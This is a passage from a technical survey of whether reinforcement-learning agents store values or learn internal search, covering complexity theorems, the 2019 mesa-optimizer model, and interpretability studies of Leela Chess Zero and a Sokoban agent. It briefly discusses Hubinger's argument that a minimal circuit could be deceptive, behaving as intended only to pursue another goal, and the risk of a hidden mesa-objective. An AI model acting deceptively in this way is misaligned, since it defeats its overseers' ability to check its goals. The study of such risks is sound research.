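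An older theorem, from *A Note on the Representational Incompatibility of Function Approximation and Factored Dynamics* (Allender, Arora and colleagues, 2002), does not depend on fixed depth. It concerns factored tasks, which describe each state by many variables, where the next value of each variable depends on only a few of the current ones. Researchers already knew that finding the best policy from such a description can be intractable. They did not know whether there is always a compact version of that policy, which a long enough training run could find and store.

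Assuming that PSPACE is not contained in P/poly, Allender and colleagues proved that there is a family of factored tasks, one for each size, whose good policies are too complex for polynomial-size circuits. This holds even for policies that earn only a polynomially small fraction of the best possible reward. The assumption means that polynomial-size circuits of any depth can't solve every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory.

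The proof uses the fact that every PSPACE problem has a protocol in which a weak verifier asks random questions and an all-powerful prover can convince it of correct answers but almost never of false ones. In the task, the agent plays the prover and gets a reward if it convinces the verifier. If a small circuit could play the prover well, combining it with the verifier would give a small circuit that solves the original problem, which contradicts the assumption.

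Unlike the limit in Dong and colleagues' task, this theorem rules out fast searches as well as stored policies, because a polynomial-size circuit can carry out any search that takes polynomial time. A model and a search program would still describe good behavior much more briefly than a table, but the search could take far too long to be useful.

### The complexity results of October 2026

Some well-known assumptions about computational difficulty turned out to be false in the fall of 2026. OpenAI refuted the exponential time hypothesis, according to which every algorithm for 3-SAT needs time that grows exponentially with the number of variables. Lance Fortnow, a complexity theorist, gives the new bound in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Apart from a polynomial factor, the running time for $n$ variables is

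$$2^{O\left(n \log\log n / \sqrt{\log n}\right)}$$

The exponent grows more slowly than $n$, which refutes the hypothesis. In a polynomial-time algorithm it could grow no faster than $\log n$, but here it grows much faster.

None of the theorems about stored values uses the exponential time hypothesis. The theorems by Dong and colleagues and by Zhu and colleagues need no unproven assumption. The others assume that certain problems have no polynomial-size circuits of the relevant kind, and an algorithm slower than every polynomial doesn't contradict that assumption. The refutation does rule out the stronger claim that computing the values in Feng and Zhong's first task must take exponential time.

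It also makes no difference for tasks of realistic size. Szeider (2026), in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that the algorithm tries every assignment for any formula with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, which includes every formula that fits in a computer's memory.

OpenAI had released hundreds of other mathematical results earlier that month, but Fortnow wrote in Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026) that none of them brought the question of whether P equals NP closer to an answer. In November, Anthropic proved a result in the opposite direction, showing that a certain polynomial has no polynomial-size circuit made of additions and multiplications. Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) describes this result as settling the algebraic version of the question. The original question was still open on December 3, when Fortnow advised readers in Computational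 Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) not to expect AI to settle it soon.

### Ordinary tasks

The theorems prove that hard tasks exist, but most describe what happens as tasks grow without limit. They don't give a size at which a particular network will fail on chess or on a robot arm. Feng and Zhong's results also require the network to be right for every formula, even the hardest, while a trained agent only needs good values in the states it is likely to meet. Many formulas are easy to solve or easy to recognize as unsolvable. Allender and colleagues' theorem is less open to this objection, because their construction can be adjusted so that every small policy does badly on a sizable share of states, though they did choose the task to be hard.

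Values can also be simpler than the rules. If a video game has an elaborate moving background that never affects the score, an accurate model has to predict the background, but the value function doesn't need to represent it.

Experiments on common simulated robots give some support to the idea that values are harder to store. Zhu and colleagues trained small networks, with two hidden layers of 32 neurons, to reproduce the movements, rewards and action values in five robot tasks. The errors were consistently largest for the action values. Feng and Zhong also found the largest errors for values in four tasks, with the policy's errors second largest. In both studies, the "optimal" values came from another trained agent, so some network had already stored them.

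Dong and colleagues looked for a realistic task whose optimal action values a large enough network couldn't represent, but didn't find one. They tried several, including a humanoid robot that has to reach different goals and a robot hand that turns a cube. A four-step search on top of the stored values helped agents learn some of the harder tasks from less experience. But in the tasks where the agent trained until it stopped improving, the search no longer raised its score.

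## The 2019 argument that optimization during training replaces optimization at run time

If a task's values are too irregular for a network to store, as in the theorems about circuits, a successful agent has to compute something at decision time. For most tasks, training could store a good policy instead. The 2019 paper on mesa-optimizers includes a simple model of how much optimization would happen during training and how much at run time.

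### Bits of optimization at two levels

Hubinger and colleagues start from the hypothesis that doing consistently well in an environment takes some minimum amount of optimization. They measure optimization in bits, where each bit cuts the remaining options in half. The maze with the goal in its top left corner has fifteen ordinary squares with four moves in each, so there are 4¹⁵, or 2³⁰, possible policies. Nine squares have two equally good moves and six have only one, which makes 2⁹ optimal policies. Getting from 2³⁰ to 2⁹ takes 21 halvings, or 21 bits.

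The base optimizer can do all of the optimization during training by selecting a finely tuned policy, or it can select an algorithm that does some of the optimization each time it runs. In 2019, developers typically used far more computation to train a network than to run it, so Hubinger and colleagues thought the base optimizer would usually do most of the optimization and produce a network of tuned heuristics.

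Their model describes an environment with $N$ different instances, each of which needs a completely different policy. The base optimizer has $P$ bits to spend, roughly in proportion to the number of training steps. The learned algorithm applies $x$ bits of its own optimization in each instance, and $f(x)$ is what the base optimizer must spend to find an algorithm capable of that. The remaining $P - f(x)$ bits go into tuning the policy directly, spread over all $N$ instances. The $x$ bits are not divided by $N$, because the algorithm can apply all of them to the instance in front of it. If the base optimizer picks the amount $x^*$ that gives each instance the most optimization in total, then

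$$x^* = \arg\max_x \left[\frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x\right]$$

where $f(x)$ can't exceed $P$.

Hubinger and colleagues don't specify $f$. Suppose that $f(x) = x^2$, so that each additional internal bit uses more of the budget than the last, and that $P$ = 10,000. Setting the derivative to zero gives $x = N/2$. The number of internal bits can't exceed 100, because 100² uses up the whole budget.

| Instances ($N$) | Internal bits ($x^*$) | Bits per instance from tuning | Total per instance | Total with tuning alone |
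|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 997.5 | 1,002.5 | 1,000 |
| 50 | 25 | 187.5 | 212.5 | 200 |
| 100 | 50 | 75 | 125 | 100 |
| 200 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 50 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 10 |

With ten instances, the learned algorithm does 5 bits of optimization itself, which hardly matters. With 1,000, it does 100 bits, and training contributes nothing directly to any single instance. The total is then ten times what tuning alone could achieve. Internal optimization supplies more than half of the total when there are at least 116 instances.

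### Values that many instances share

In the model, the instances have nothing in common, but value learning depends on what situations share. If each bit of tuning helps with $k$ instances instead of one, $N$ instances need only as much tuning as $N/k$ unrelated ones. With 1,000 instances and $k = 100$, the effective $N$ is 10. The best amount of internal optimization falls from 100 bits to 5, and training again contributes 997.5 bits per instance.

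The maze has some of this overlap if each starting square counts as an instance. Separate shortest routes from all fifteen squares would contain 48 moves in total, but the stored policy contains only fifteen, because a route from the far corner passes through squares where other routes begin. A neural network can share even more, because it uses the same weights for every position.

Value learning should therefore reduce the pressure toward internal search wherever values carry over from one instance to another. Values learned for a goal in one corner of the maze, however, don't help when the goal is in the opposite corner. In chess, general principles apply to many positions, but the move that forces mate in five may depend on the exact placement of every piece. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that this makes $N$ ambiguous. An environment with a fixed overall layout and random details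 has few instances at the level of layout and a huge number at the level of detail.

### The model's assumptions

Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model. It assumes that $f$ barely depends on the environment, because optimization works in much the same way everywhere. This is questionable, since a search is only useful if it considers the right options, predicts their consequences and evaluates the results correctly, and a network has to learn to do this for its particular environment. Inaccurate values probably explain why one-step search did so badly in Hamrick and colleagues' Sokoban test. If $f$ grows with diversity, the conclusion can fail. With $f(x) = Nx^2/10$, which matches the earlier $f$ for ten instances, the best $x$ stays at 5 up to 4,000 instances.

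Training also has to find the internal optimizer. Gradient descent makes small changes that mostly have to improve performance, and Hubinger and colleagues point out that a search may bring no benefit until much of it is in place. A start-up cost captures part of this problem. If any internal optimization costs 2,500 bits before the first useful one, so that $f(x) = 2{,}500 + x^2$ for $x$ above 0, then some internal optimization is better than none only if

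$$\frac{N}{4} > \frac{2{,}500}{N}, \quad\text{or}\quad N > 100$$

With ten instances, the learned algorithm would now do no search at all.

The formula adds tuning and internal optimization together as if neither affected the other. Sweeps and levels of search do add up this way in the maze. In AlphaZero, however, a better network makes each simulation more informative. If this also happened inside a network, training could favor both even when $N$ is small.

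The model also treats all instances alike, since it assumes that the base optimizer maximizes the minimum performance. Ordinary reinforcement learning maximizes average reward, so training mostly tunes the agent for common situations. If ten of the 1,000 instances made up 99% of an agent's experience, stored heuristics for those ten could earn nearly all the available reward. Internal search would mainly help with the rare instances, so training would do little to encourage it.

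The numbers in the table shouldn't be taken as a forecast for any real network, though none of this shows that the two-level picture is wrong. Even the bits are hard to count. One could define the bits spent in training by the fraction of possible weight settings that perform at least as well as the trained network, but for a large network that fraction is far too small to estimate by random sampling.

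### Running time and memory

The formula leaves out the time that internal optimization takes after training. Hubinger and colleagues expect a penalty on running time to favor computing in advance. Suppose each internal bit is worth $1-\lambda$ bits after the penalty. With $f(x) = x^2$, the best amount of internal optimization is $N(1-\lambda)/2$ bits, up to the same limit of 100. For $\lambda = 0.8$, the agent with 100 instances does 10 bits of internal optimization instead of 50. The agent with 1,000 instances still does 100, so enough diversity can outweigh a time penalty unless the penalty cancels the whole benefit.

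In most networks the time limit is fixed, because the developers choose the number of layers before training. *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search*, a 2022 post, argues that search would therefore take up some of the network's fixed steps and memory, which could have gone into a better policy. The post predicts that training will usually produce something closer to a diffuse bundle of heuristics. It makes an exception for environments with few regularities, such as randomly generated mazes, where a network may have no shortcut to use in place of search.

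*Clarifying mesa-optimization* adds a reason that applies to networks whose layers have separate weights. A search repeats the same step, which an ordinary program can store once and loop over, but these networks need a copy of the step in every layer that performs it. The post predicts that such networks will mix heuristics with fragments of search. For example, a network trained on small knapsack problems (choosing the most valuable items that fit within a weight limit) is predicted not to rediscover the standard dynamic programming solution. Dynamic programming is the family of methods that includes Bellman backups.

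Recurrent networks can loop, since they apply the same weights at every time step and pass activations forward. Hubinger and colleagues expect this to favor internal optimization, because the network can save intermediate results and keep working on them at the next step. Recurrent agents have also raised the question of whether training can produce a second learning algorithm inside the first. In *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, Millidge makes a related distinction between optimizers within one pass through the network and optimizers that form across several passes. A fixed number of layers makes it hard to fit a powerful optimizer into one pass, but one could form across several if earlier passes leave information for later ones, as happens when a language model reads the text it has already written.

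### Short descriptions

Selecting for short descriptions favors search. Hubinger and colleagues imagine training on a single long, complicated maze. A stored route has to specify every turn, while a general path-finding program has the same length for any maze. If the program takes 2,000 bits to write down and each move takes 2 bits, the program is shorter than any route of more than 1,000 moves. A base optimizer that selects for short descriptions might therefore produce a solver for all mazes after training on only one.

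This argument can therefore apply without a diverse environment. Hubinger and colleagues think it works best for tasks with many varied details and a common structure, such as chess, where the same search procedure is useful in every position. In tic-tac-toe, by contrast, a few simple rules are enough for perfect play, so training need not produce a search. They also suggest that a network trained to predict people, who often plan, might reuse what it learned about planning to make its own plans.

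It is less clear that gradient descent selects for short descriptions. Neural networks tend to fit simple functions, but a simple function is not necessarily one that a short program can compute. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith considers discussions of this topic "often problematically vague" about what simplicity means and how training selects for it. Measuring simplicity by code length also ignores running time. *Gradient descent doesn’t select for inner search* gives the example of bogosort, which is probably one of the shortest sorting programs but is extremely slow, because it shuffles a list at random until the list happens to be in order.

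For a similar reason, the example of human brains, which do plan, may not carry over to neural networks. Evolution selects DNA, and a limited amount of DNA has to specify a whole brain, which favors compact designs. Gradient descent instead sets every weight directly, a difference Hubinger and colleagues note themselves.

### The smallest circuit for a task

A strong enough penalty on computation might rule out internal search completely. Hubinger and colleagues offer the speculative conjecture that neither the smallest nor the shallowest Boolean circuit that solves a problem can be a mesa-optimizer. Paul Christiano had asked a similar question in *Open question* (2018) and described an obstacle to answering it. The natural proof would take a circuit containing an unwanted optimizer, remove the optimizer and get a smaller circuit that still works. If the optimizer is disguised well enough,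 no efficient procedure can do this.

Later in 2019, Hubinger argued in *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* that a small circuit can still be dangerous. If the smallest circuit that solves some task uses search, then one can construct a task whose smallest circuit is deceptive, meaning that it behaves as intended only to reach some other goal.

Abram Demski, another AI alignment researcher, at first thought that the smallest circuit would never search, but would do something closer to memorizing the results of a search, with some compression. A commenter replied that a circuit with about $t^2$ gates can simulate any program that runs for $t$ steps. Since a table for inputs of $n$ bits needs about $2^n$ entries, Demski then concluded that the smallest circuit would memorize the results of a search that takes longer than exponential time and would run any faster search.

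For a search that takes $n^3$ steps, the circuit needs about $n^6$ gates. With 20 input bits, that is 64 million gates, so a memorized table of about one million entries is smaller. With 40 bits, the circuit needs about 4 billion gates and the table needs about a trillion entries, so the search circuit is smaller. This boundary between memorizing and searching is only approximate. By the same estimate, a search of $2^{n/2}$ steps already needs a circuit as large as the table. Some problems also have a shortcut that is smaller than either.

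Ordinary neural networks are limited in both size and depth. A limit on depth can favor storing results where a limit on size would favor search, provided the network is large enough to store them. A circuit can compare its input with every entry of a table in parallel and combine the results in a little more than $n$ layers of gates, but a search in which each step depends on the one before needs at least one layer per step. For 40 input bits, the table needs fewer than 50 layers and the search needs at least 64,000.

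### Search supplied by the programmers

Hubinger and colleagues suggest that programmers could reduce the need for a learned search by supplying one, such as the tree search in AlphaZero. This effect does not follow from their formula alone, because a supplied search that adds $s$ bits to every instance raises the total equally for every $x$ and leaves $x^*$ unchanged. The safeguard works only if further optimization becomes less useful at some point. For example, if a task needs 100 bits for perfect play and the supplied search provides 90, the network has little to gain from a search of its own.

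The safeguard may also depend on how training uses the search. If AlphaZero's network looked a few moves ahead in its activations, it could predict the tree search's recommendations better and get a lower loss. Training on search results might therefore encourage internal search, which the supplied search was meant to make unnecessary.

Programmers who supply the search have the advantage of knowing where to find the objective it maximizes. In AlphaZero, this is the network's estimate of a position's value, which they can inspect, test or replace. If the search were learned, they would first have to locate its objective among the weights. But the value estimate is also learned, so a supplied search can still maximize the wrong objective.

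### A prediction about chess

Hubinger and colleagues doubted that training could do all the optimization for chess, shogi and Go, since the best programs in 2019 searched during play. If someone trained a plain DQN agent to play chess well, they wrote, it "plausibly would have to learn to internally perform something like a tree search." Value learning would then have produced a mesa-optimizer. They assumed reasonable limits on computation, because a large enough Q-network could store the best move for every position.

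A critic in the online discussion of the paper expected that a very large set of heuristics could play good chess without any search. Another commenter described a game where this seems impossible. The game starts with a random string. Each turn, the player adds A or B, and the program replaces the result with its SHA-256 hash, a scrambled code designed to have no usable pattern. After ten turns, the first bit decides whether the player wins. The player has no obvious heuristic for choosing the better letter and would have to try up to 1,024 sequences. Chess has far more patterns that carry over between positions, and how much they can replace search is an empirical question.

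The ChessBench network later played strong chess without being given a search algorithm, but it didn't learn by Bellman backups, so it wasn't the kind of agent the prediction was about. To find out whether such a network searches internally, researchers have to examine its activations, as they have since done with Leela Chess Zero.

The same uncertainty applied to other strong agents. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Hubinger guessed that OpenAI Five, which played the video game Dota 2 at a professional level, relied on heuristics and did little search. Hubinger also guessed that most networks of the time were not mesa-optimizers, but said nobody could look inside them well enough to know. Dota 2 has an enormous variety of situations, so if the guess about OpenAI Five was right, many of them must have been similar enough for the same heuristics to work.

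### Whether choosing by stored Q-values is search

Hubinger and colleagues say that a table can never be a mesa-optimizer, because it learns the output for each input separately. In their model, a table's $x$ is always 0. But an agent that picks the action with the highest stored Q-value does, as a whole, meet their definition of an optimizer if the definition is read literally.

*Gradient descent doesn’t select for inner search* gives some support to this reading. It defines search as evaluating multiple candidates before returning the best one, and treats search as a matter of degree. By that standard, comparing four moves in a maze is a very small search of at most 2 bits. The ChessBench program, with about 30 legal moves to compare, does up to about 5 bits of search. The values also summarize long-term consequences, so the comparison steers the agent toward future reward.

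This reading is too broad because it applies to any policy. If the action a policy takes is given a score of 1 and every other action a score of 0, the policy counts as a search for the highest score. Hubinger and colleagues consider this kind of objective for a bottle cap's behavior and dismiss it as uninformative. *Clarifying mesa-optimization* likewise warns that a literal reading might count ordinary components of a transformer as search.

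Stored Q-values also don't contain a separate objective. Each one combines the reward, the workings of the environment and the agent's later choices. Given the environment, one can recover a reward by rearranging the Bellman equation:

$$r(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\,\max_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

Every table of Q-values is optimal for the reward that this formula gives. For the finished values in the maze, the formula returns the true reward. After only three sweeps, moving from four steps away from the goal to three has a Q-value of 0, while the best Q-value at the next square is 0.81. The recovered reward is 0 − 0.9 × 0.81, or about −0.73. The half-trained agent is therefore optimal for a reward that penalizes approaching the goal from that distance, and the penalty is there only because training is unfinished.

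In practice, an agent that searches with a model can pursue a new objective as soon as it has one, whereas the maze agent kept heading for the old corner until new backups corrected its table. *Clarifying mesa-optimization* compares stored heuristics to the intuitions of a chess grandmaster who has one second to move. Years of calculation shaped those intuitions, but the grandmaster has almost no time to calculate now. Millidge likewise classifies Q-learning as amortized optimization.

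The question matters little for a table. Programmers wrote the comparison and training only filled in the numbers, so the learned part does not search under either reading. An agent that stores state values and uses a model to predict where each action leads does search, but only one step ahead.

Whether a Q-network optimizes at run time depends on how it computes the Q-values it compares. A network that recognizes features of the position and one that searches in its activations could give the same Q-values in every position seen during training.

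## Leela Chess Zero: look-ahead inside a single pass of the network

A network that learned chess from search results might choose moves by recognizing features that usually accompany good ones, such as a knight that can attack two pieces at once. It might also look ahead, working out what would follow a move before choosing it.

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Jenner, Kapur and colleagues studied whether T82, the Leela network from the ChessBench tournament, looks ahead within a single pass, without the engine's tree search. T82 had learned to predict the results of searches by an earlier Leela network.

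T82 has fifteen layers, numbered 0 to 14. It keeps a separate list of 768 numbers for each of the 64 squares and updates these lists in every layer. At the end, it scores each move using only the lists for the square the piece leaves and the square it lands on. Jenner and colleagues guessed that the network also stores information about later moves on the squares those moves involve, so they had specific squares to examine.

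### Selecting the positions

The researchers started with 900,000 puzzles from Lichess, each with one winning move and a known best continuation. They count each player's turn as one move, so the second move is the opponent's reply and the third is the player's next move. In one example, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White checkmates by moving a rook to h4. If T82 looks ahead here, information about the rook's move to h4 should affect the probability it gives to the knight move.

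They dropped every puzzle in which a much weaker network gave any of the player's correct moves a probability above 10%. They kept the rest only if T82 gave each of those moves at least 50% and the weaker network gave the opponent's reply at least 50%. This left about 22,500 puzzles, or 2.5% of the original set. The results therefore apply to hard tactical positions that T82 gets right, and may be weak evidence of how it chooses moves in quiet ones.

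The selection also favored sacrifices. In 83% of the remaining puzzles, compared with 47% of the original set, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually to capture the piece that just moved there. All the effects were weaker in puzzles where the reply lands on a different square.

### Three tests

The first test copies activations from one position into another. Jenner and colleagues altered each puzzle's position by adding or removing a pawn or by moving another piece. To keep the difference subtle, they chose an alteration that made the original solution a bad move according to T82 but hardly changed the weak network's output. They then ran T82 on the original position, but replaced the activations of one square in one layer with those from the altered position. If the correct move became less likely, that square held information that T82 needed.

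They measured the effect in log odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the probability of the correct move. If the correct move starts at 50%, a drop of $d$ in log odds lowers its probability to $1/(1+e^d)$.

Swapping the third move's landing square in layer 10 lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to take a move from 50% to 13%. The largest effect in each puzzle from any other square, excluding the altered square and the first move's landing square, averaged only 0.55, enough to take a move from 50% to 37%. The altered square mattered most in the early layers, the third move's landing square became important in the middle layers, and the first move's landing square mattered most in the late layers.

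The second test disables the links that carry information between squares. A transformer passes this information through attention heads, each with a table of weights that set how much every square receives from every other square. When the researchers swapped the outputs of T82's 360 heads one at a time, head 12 in layer 12 stood out. In 30% of the puzzles, the largest of that head's 4,096 weights linked the third move's landing square to the first move's.

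Setting this weight to zero lowered the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles, enough to reduce a move's probability from 50% to below 18%. That is a large effect for one of the roughly 1.5 million attention weights the network computes per position. Setting the head's other 4,095 weights to zero had a much smaller effect. In most puzzles the single weight mattered less, and other heads may carry similar information.

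Jenner and colleagues also found 78 heads whose links follow the moves of a knight, bishop or rook. In the example, a rook head could link h4 to the squares a rook there would attack. In the heads for the piece making the third move, the researchers cut the links that carry information out of that move's landing square. They kept the link to the square the piece came from, so that the network could still represent the move itself. In 60% of puzzles with continuations longer than three moves, this lowered the log odds by at least 1.5. Cutting the same links in the heads for other pieces had little effect. T82 therefore seems to use some of the third move's consequences as well as the move itself.

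In the third test, the researchers trained a probe, a small model that tries to read a particular fact from a network's activations. Their probe receives the first move's landing square, $t_1$, and predicts the third move's landing square, $t_3$:

$$P(t_3 = y \mid t_1) = \operatorname{softmax}_y\bigl(h_y^\top U^\top V\, h_{t_1}\bigr)$$

Here $h_y$ is the list of activations for square $y$, $U$ and $V$ are the probe's learned matrices, and the softmax turns the 64 scores into probabilities. On puzzles not used in its training, the probe was right 92% of the time using the activations after layer 12. The same kind of probe reached only 15% on a copy of the network with random weights, so the probe was not solving the puzzles by itself.

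A probe can find information that the network never uses, but the swapping and cutting experiments show that T82 does use information stored on the third move's square. The probe helps identify what that information is. Jenner and colleagues repeated the first two tests on T82's estimate of the chance of winning, with similar results.

### Longer lines and alternative moves

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, extended the tests to the fifth and seventh moves, the player's own third and fourth. The signal was weaker for later moves. A probe could read the seventh move's landing square only slightly better than from a random network, and swapping that square had a small effect in most groups of puzzles. Seven moves seems close to the limit of T82's look-ahead.

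Head 12 in layer 12 also carries information from the fifth move's square to the first move's square and, more weakly, from the seventh's. Its response depends on how the landing squares of three successive moves are related, and the same relation can occur at the beginning of a line or later. This suggests that T82 learned a fairly general mechanism rather than a separate rule for each distance.

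The mechanism is far from universal. This head mattered most when the opponent captured the piece that had just moved, and in some groups of three-move puzzles no single head had much effect. The head was also more important in lines that end in checkmate, while another head in the same layer was more important in longer lines without checkmate. The effect of the fifth move's square ranged from strong to negligible across puzzle groups.

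Jenner and colleagues followed only the best line in each puzzle and did not test whether T82 compares it with others. Cruz therefore searched more than four million puzzles for positions where T82 gave two first moves a probability of at least 30% each and gave high probability to one continuation of each. Only 609 met all the conditions. Swapping the landing square of the alternative line's third move often made the main line's first move more likely, and the same held with the two lines exchanged. The effects were modest, and the groups Cruz plots contain 36 to 111 puzzles each.

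Part of this effect is automatic, because the probabilities of all the moves add up to 1. If two moves have 50% each and a swap lowers the score of one by 1, the other rises to 73%, even if the network scored them independently. The experiment still shows that T82 uses information about the continuation of more than one candidate move. Cruz acknowledges that the results can't distinguish true planning from sophisticated pattern matching. T82 might, for instance, recognize a knight sacrifice and the rook mate that follows it as a single familiar pattern.

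### Solutions lost in the last layers

Sandmann and colleagues also tested for look-ahead in the puzzles whose solutions T82 finds in a middle layer and then discards. To get a move from each layer, they switched off the contributions of all later layers and sent the result to the network's output. Playing strength rose only slightly between layer 5 and layer 10, from 993 to 1082 Elo points. The complete network reached 2268, so the last four layers add more than half of its rating.

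In one puzzle, the probability of the winning rook sacrifice fell from 88% after layer 10 to 12% in the final output, where the top move was a rook check that gave up no material. Sandmann and colleagues collected 8,648 puzzles in which the network discarded the solution in this way, using selection criteria close to those of Jenner and colleagues. The solution involved a sacrifice in 87% of these puzzles, and the network played a quiet move instead of the solution in 68% of them.

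Look-ahead worked normally in these positions. The third move's landing square was again unusually important in the middle layers, and cutting the single link in head 12 again had a large effect in more than 10% of puzzles. A probe could read the third move's landing square with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in puzzles that T82 solved. In 97.0% of the failures, T82's value estimate was higher after the correct move than after the move it chose.

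Sandmann and colleagues suspected that a learned preference for safe play was responsible. Using evaluation terms from an old version of Stockfish, they found that the late layers put more weight on king safety and on reducing the opponent's threats. They steered the network by adding a fixed vector to its activations after layer 13. They had calculated this vector from ordinary positions to make T82 give less weight to the opponent's threats. With this change, T82 solved 71.7% of the 8,648 puzzles.

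That percentage probably overstates how many failures the preference for safety explains. On a standard set of 10,000 puzzles, T82 with steering solved 62% of those in which it had found and discarded the solution, but also 34% of those that no layer had solved before, so the vector does more than protect solutions the network has already found. Steering led T82 to solve 519 puzzles it had previously failed, but also to fail 129 it had previously solved. Bold play succeeds more often in puzzles than in ordinary games, so the steered network may not be stronger overall.

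### Is this search?

To be an optimizer in the sense of Hubinger and colleagues, T82 would have to search through options and score them by an internal objective. Its options are candidate moves, and it represents parts of what would follow them. It is much less clear whether it compares those outcomes by an internal objective. Its output scores every legal move, but a network that only recognized patterns would also produce such scores.

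An obvious candidate for the objective is the estimated chance of winning, which T82 computes from the same fifteen layers as its move probabilities. Sandmann and colleagues obtained the 97.0% figure by making each of the two moves on the board and running the network again on the new position. This was a one-move search by the researchers, outside the pass in which T82 chose its move, so the figure does not show that T82 compared the moves by this estimate and ignored the result.

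Two of their examples suggest that T82 had not made this comparison itself. It estimated the player's chance of winning at 4.5% in one position and 8.3% in the other before the winning move, and at 97.9% and 99.3% after it. If the first pass had evaluated the results of the candidate moves and carried the best value back, as a Bellman backup does, the estimates before and after the move should have been close.

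These are only two positions, and T82 failed both. In the puzzles it solved, interfering with the third move's square also lowered its estimated chance of winning, so look-ahead does affect the evaluation there. None of the three studies shows that T82 evaluates the outcome of each line and chooses its move based on those evaluations. To show that, researchers would have to find where the network represents the evaluations, change one, and see whether the chosen move changes.

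"Look-ahead" describes the evidence better than "search." Simple pattern recognition doesn't explain it well either, because blocking information about what a rook could do from its *future* square makes T82 less likely to choose the right move now. T82 seems to calculate along a line of play, although the calculation may be short and rely heavily on familiar patterns.

The missing comparison is the important part for the risk that Hubinger and colleagues describe, because without it there is no known mesa-objective to check against the goal of training. In an online post also called *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner considers the results scientifically interesting but "only mildly useful for AI safety."

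### The limit set by fifteen layers

T82 is too small for anything close to an exhaustive search in one pass. With about 30 legal moves per position, there are 27,000 sequences of three moves and about 22 billion sequences of seven. Each layer of T82 holds 64 × 768 = 49,152 numbers, fewer than two for each three-move sequence. If the network searches internally, it must ignore nearly all possible move sequences.

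T82 also can't spend more computation on a harder position, as a tree search can. A single pass runs the whole network only once, so an internal search would have to evaluate positions much more crudely. It could examine several lines in parallel, but a calculation whose steps each depend on the one before has to fit into fifteen layers. Hubinger and colleagues expected such a time limit to discourage internal optimization, and the weak signal from the seventh move is compatible with that.

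### The 2019 prediction about chess

In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues doubted that training could do all the optimization for chess. That doubt now looks too strong, since T82 and the ChessBench network both play well without tree search. Adding tree search still makes Leela much stronger, however.

Their prediction that a DQN agent strong at chess would plausibly learn something like a tree search has held up better. T82 does look ahead in difficult positions, and this contributes to its choice of move. That counts against one critic of the 2019 paper, who held that a large set of heuristics would be enough. The critic was partly right, though, because T82's preference for safe moves can override what the look-ahead finds. *Clarifying mesa-optimization* predicted a similar mixture of look-ahead and heuristics.

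The results don't show that a strong network *has to* look ahead. The experiments measured how the probability of the right move changed in selected puzzles, not how much weaker T82 would be in whole games without its look-ahead. The results also don't establish that T82 is a mesa-optimizer, because they don't demonstrate that it has an objective.

T82 is also unsuitable for a direct test, because its training on search results may itself have encouraged look-ahead. The ChessBench network is unsuitable for the same reason. Jenner and colleagues suggest that it may also look ahead, because its design and strength are similar to T82's, but they did not examine it.

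A DQN agent would have no search results to learn from. Training would still reward it for computing future moves internally, because accurate Q-values depend on the same moves that a search would examine, but the agent would have to get past the errors in its early estimates. The 2019 prediction therefore remains untested for the kind of agent it was about.

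## The Sokoban agent that learned to plan under bootstrapped training

T82 learned from search results, so a cleaner test needs an agent trained without search. Researchers have studied one that plays the puzzle game Sokoban. It was trained by trial and error from bootstrapped values, without a search program or a supplied model of the game, and it learned to build and revise plans in its activations.

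### The puzzle and the network

In Sokoban, the player pushes four boxes onto four target squares in a walled area, here an eight-by-eight grid. The player can push only one box at a time and can't pull, so a box in a corner stays there and one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. Finishing a level gives a reward of 10. Pushing a box onto a target adds 1, pushing it off again subtracts 1, and every step carries a small penalty. On boards of arbitrary size, the game is PSPACE-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems in PSPACE.

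*An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (Guez, Mirza and colleagues, 2019) introduced the network, called DRC (Deep Repeated ConvLSTM). Each layer's memory is laid out like the board, with a set of numbers for every square. The layer updates these using the numbers for that square and its eight neighbors, the current board, and a summary of the whole memory. It uses the same weights at every square.

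Most of the research is on a version of the network with three layers. Before each move, it runs all three layers three times, for a total of nine layers of computation. Each run through the three layers is called a tick. The network carries its memory over to the next move, and a final part converts the memory into move probabilities and an estimate of the state's value.

After a billion steps of training on 900,000 levels, this network solved 99% of new levels of the same difficulty. A large network without memory solved 96%. Guez and colleagues also tested networks with planning built in, which did much worse. ATreeC, a close relative of the TreeQN agent that Hubinger and colleagues cite, solved 57%. A value iteration network, whose layers imitate Bellman backups, solved 56%. On a simpler task, finding a path through a grid of obstacles, the value iteration network was well ahead of DRC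 early in training and almost level with it at the end. Its built-in backups assign values to squares, which suits a maze but probably not a puzzle where every push changes the board.

### Where the bootstrapping comes in

Guez and colleagues trained DRC with an actor-critic method, in which one output of the network (the actor) gives the policy and another (the critic) estimates its value. After the agent takes action $a_t$, training compares a target $g_t$ with the critic's estimate $v_t$ and changes the weights that determine the policy $\pi$ in the direction

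$$(g_t - v_t)\,\nabla \log \pi(a_t)$$

The actor's update makes an action more likely if the result was better than the critic estimated, and less likely if it was worse. Training also moves the critic's estimate toward the target. This is a form of policy iteration, in which the critic evaluates the current policy and the actor's update improves it. Unlike Q-learning, it takes no maximum over actions.

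The target is where the bootstrapping comes in. Leaving out a correction for slightly outdated data, it is

$$g_t = r_{t+1} + \gamma\,\bigl[(1-\lambda)\,v_{t+1} + \lambda\,g_{t+1}\bigr]$$

With $\lambda = 0$, this is a one-step backup. With $\lambda = 1$, the target adds up the observed rewards until the end of the recorded stretch of play and uses the critic's estimate only at that point. The stretches were 20 moves long, while the median training level takes 30 moves to solve. So on a typical level, the target for the first move doesn't include the reward for finishing, and that reward can affect the first move's value only through the critic's estimates of later positions.

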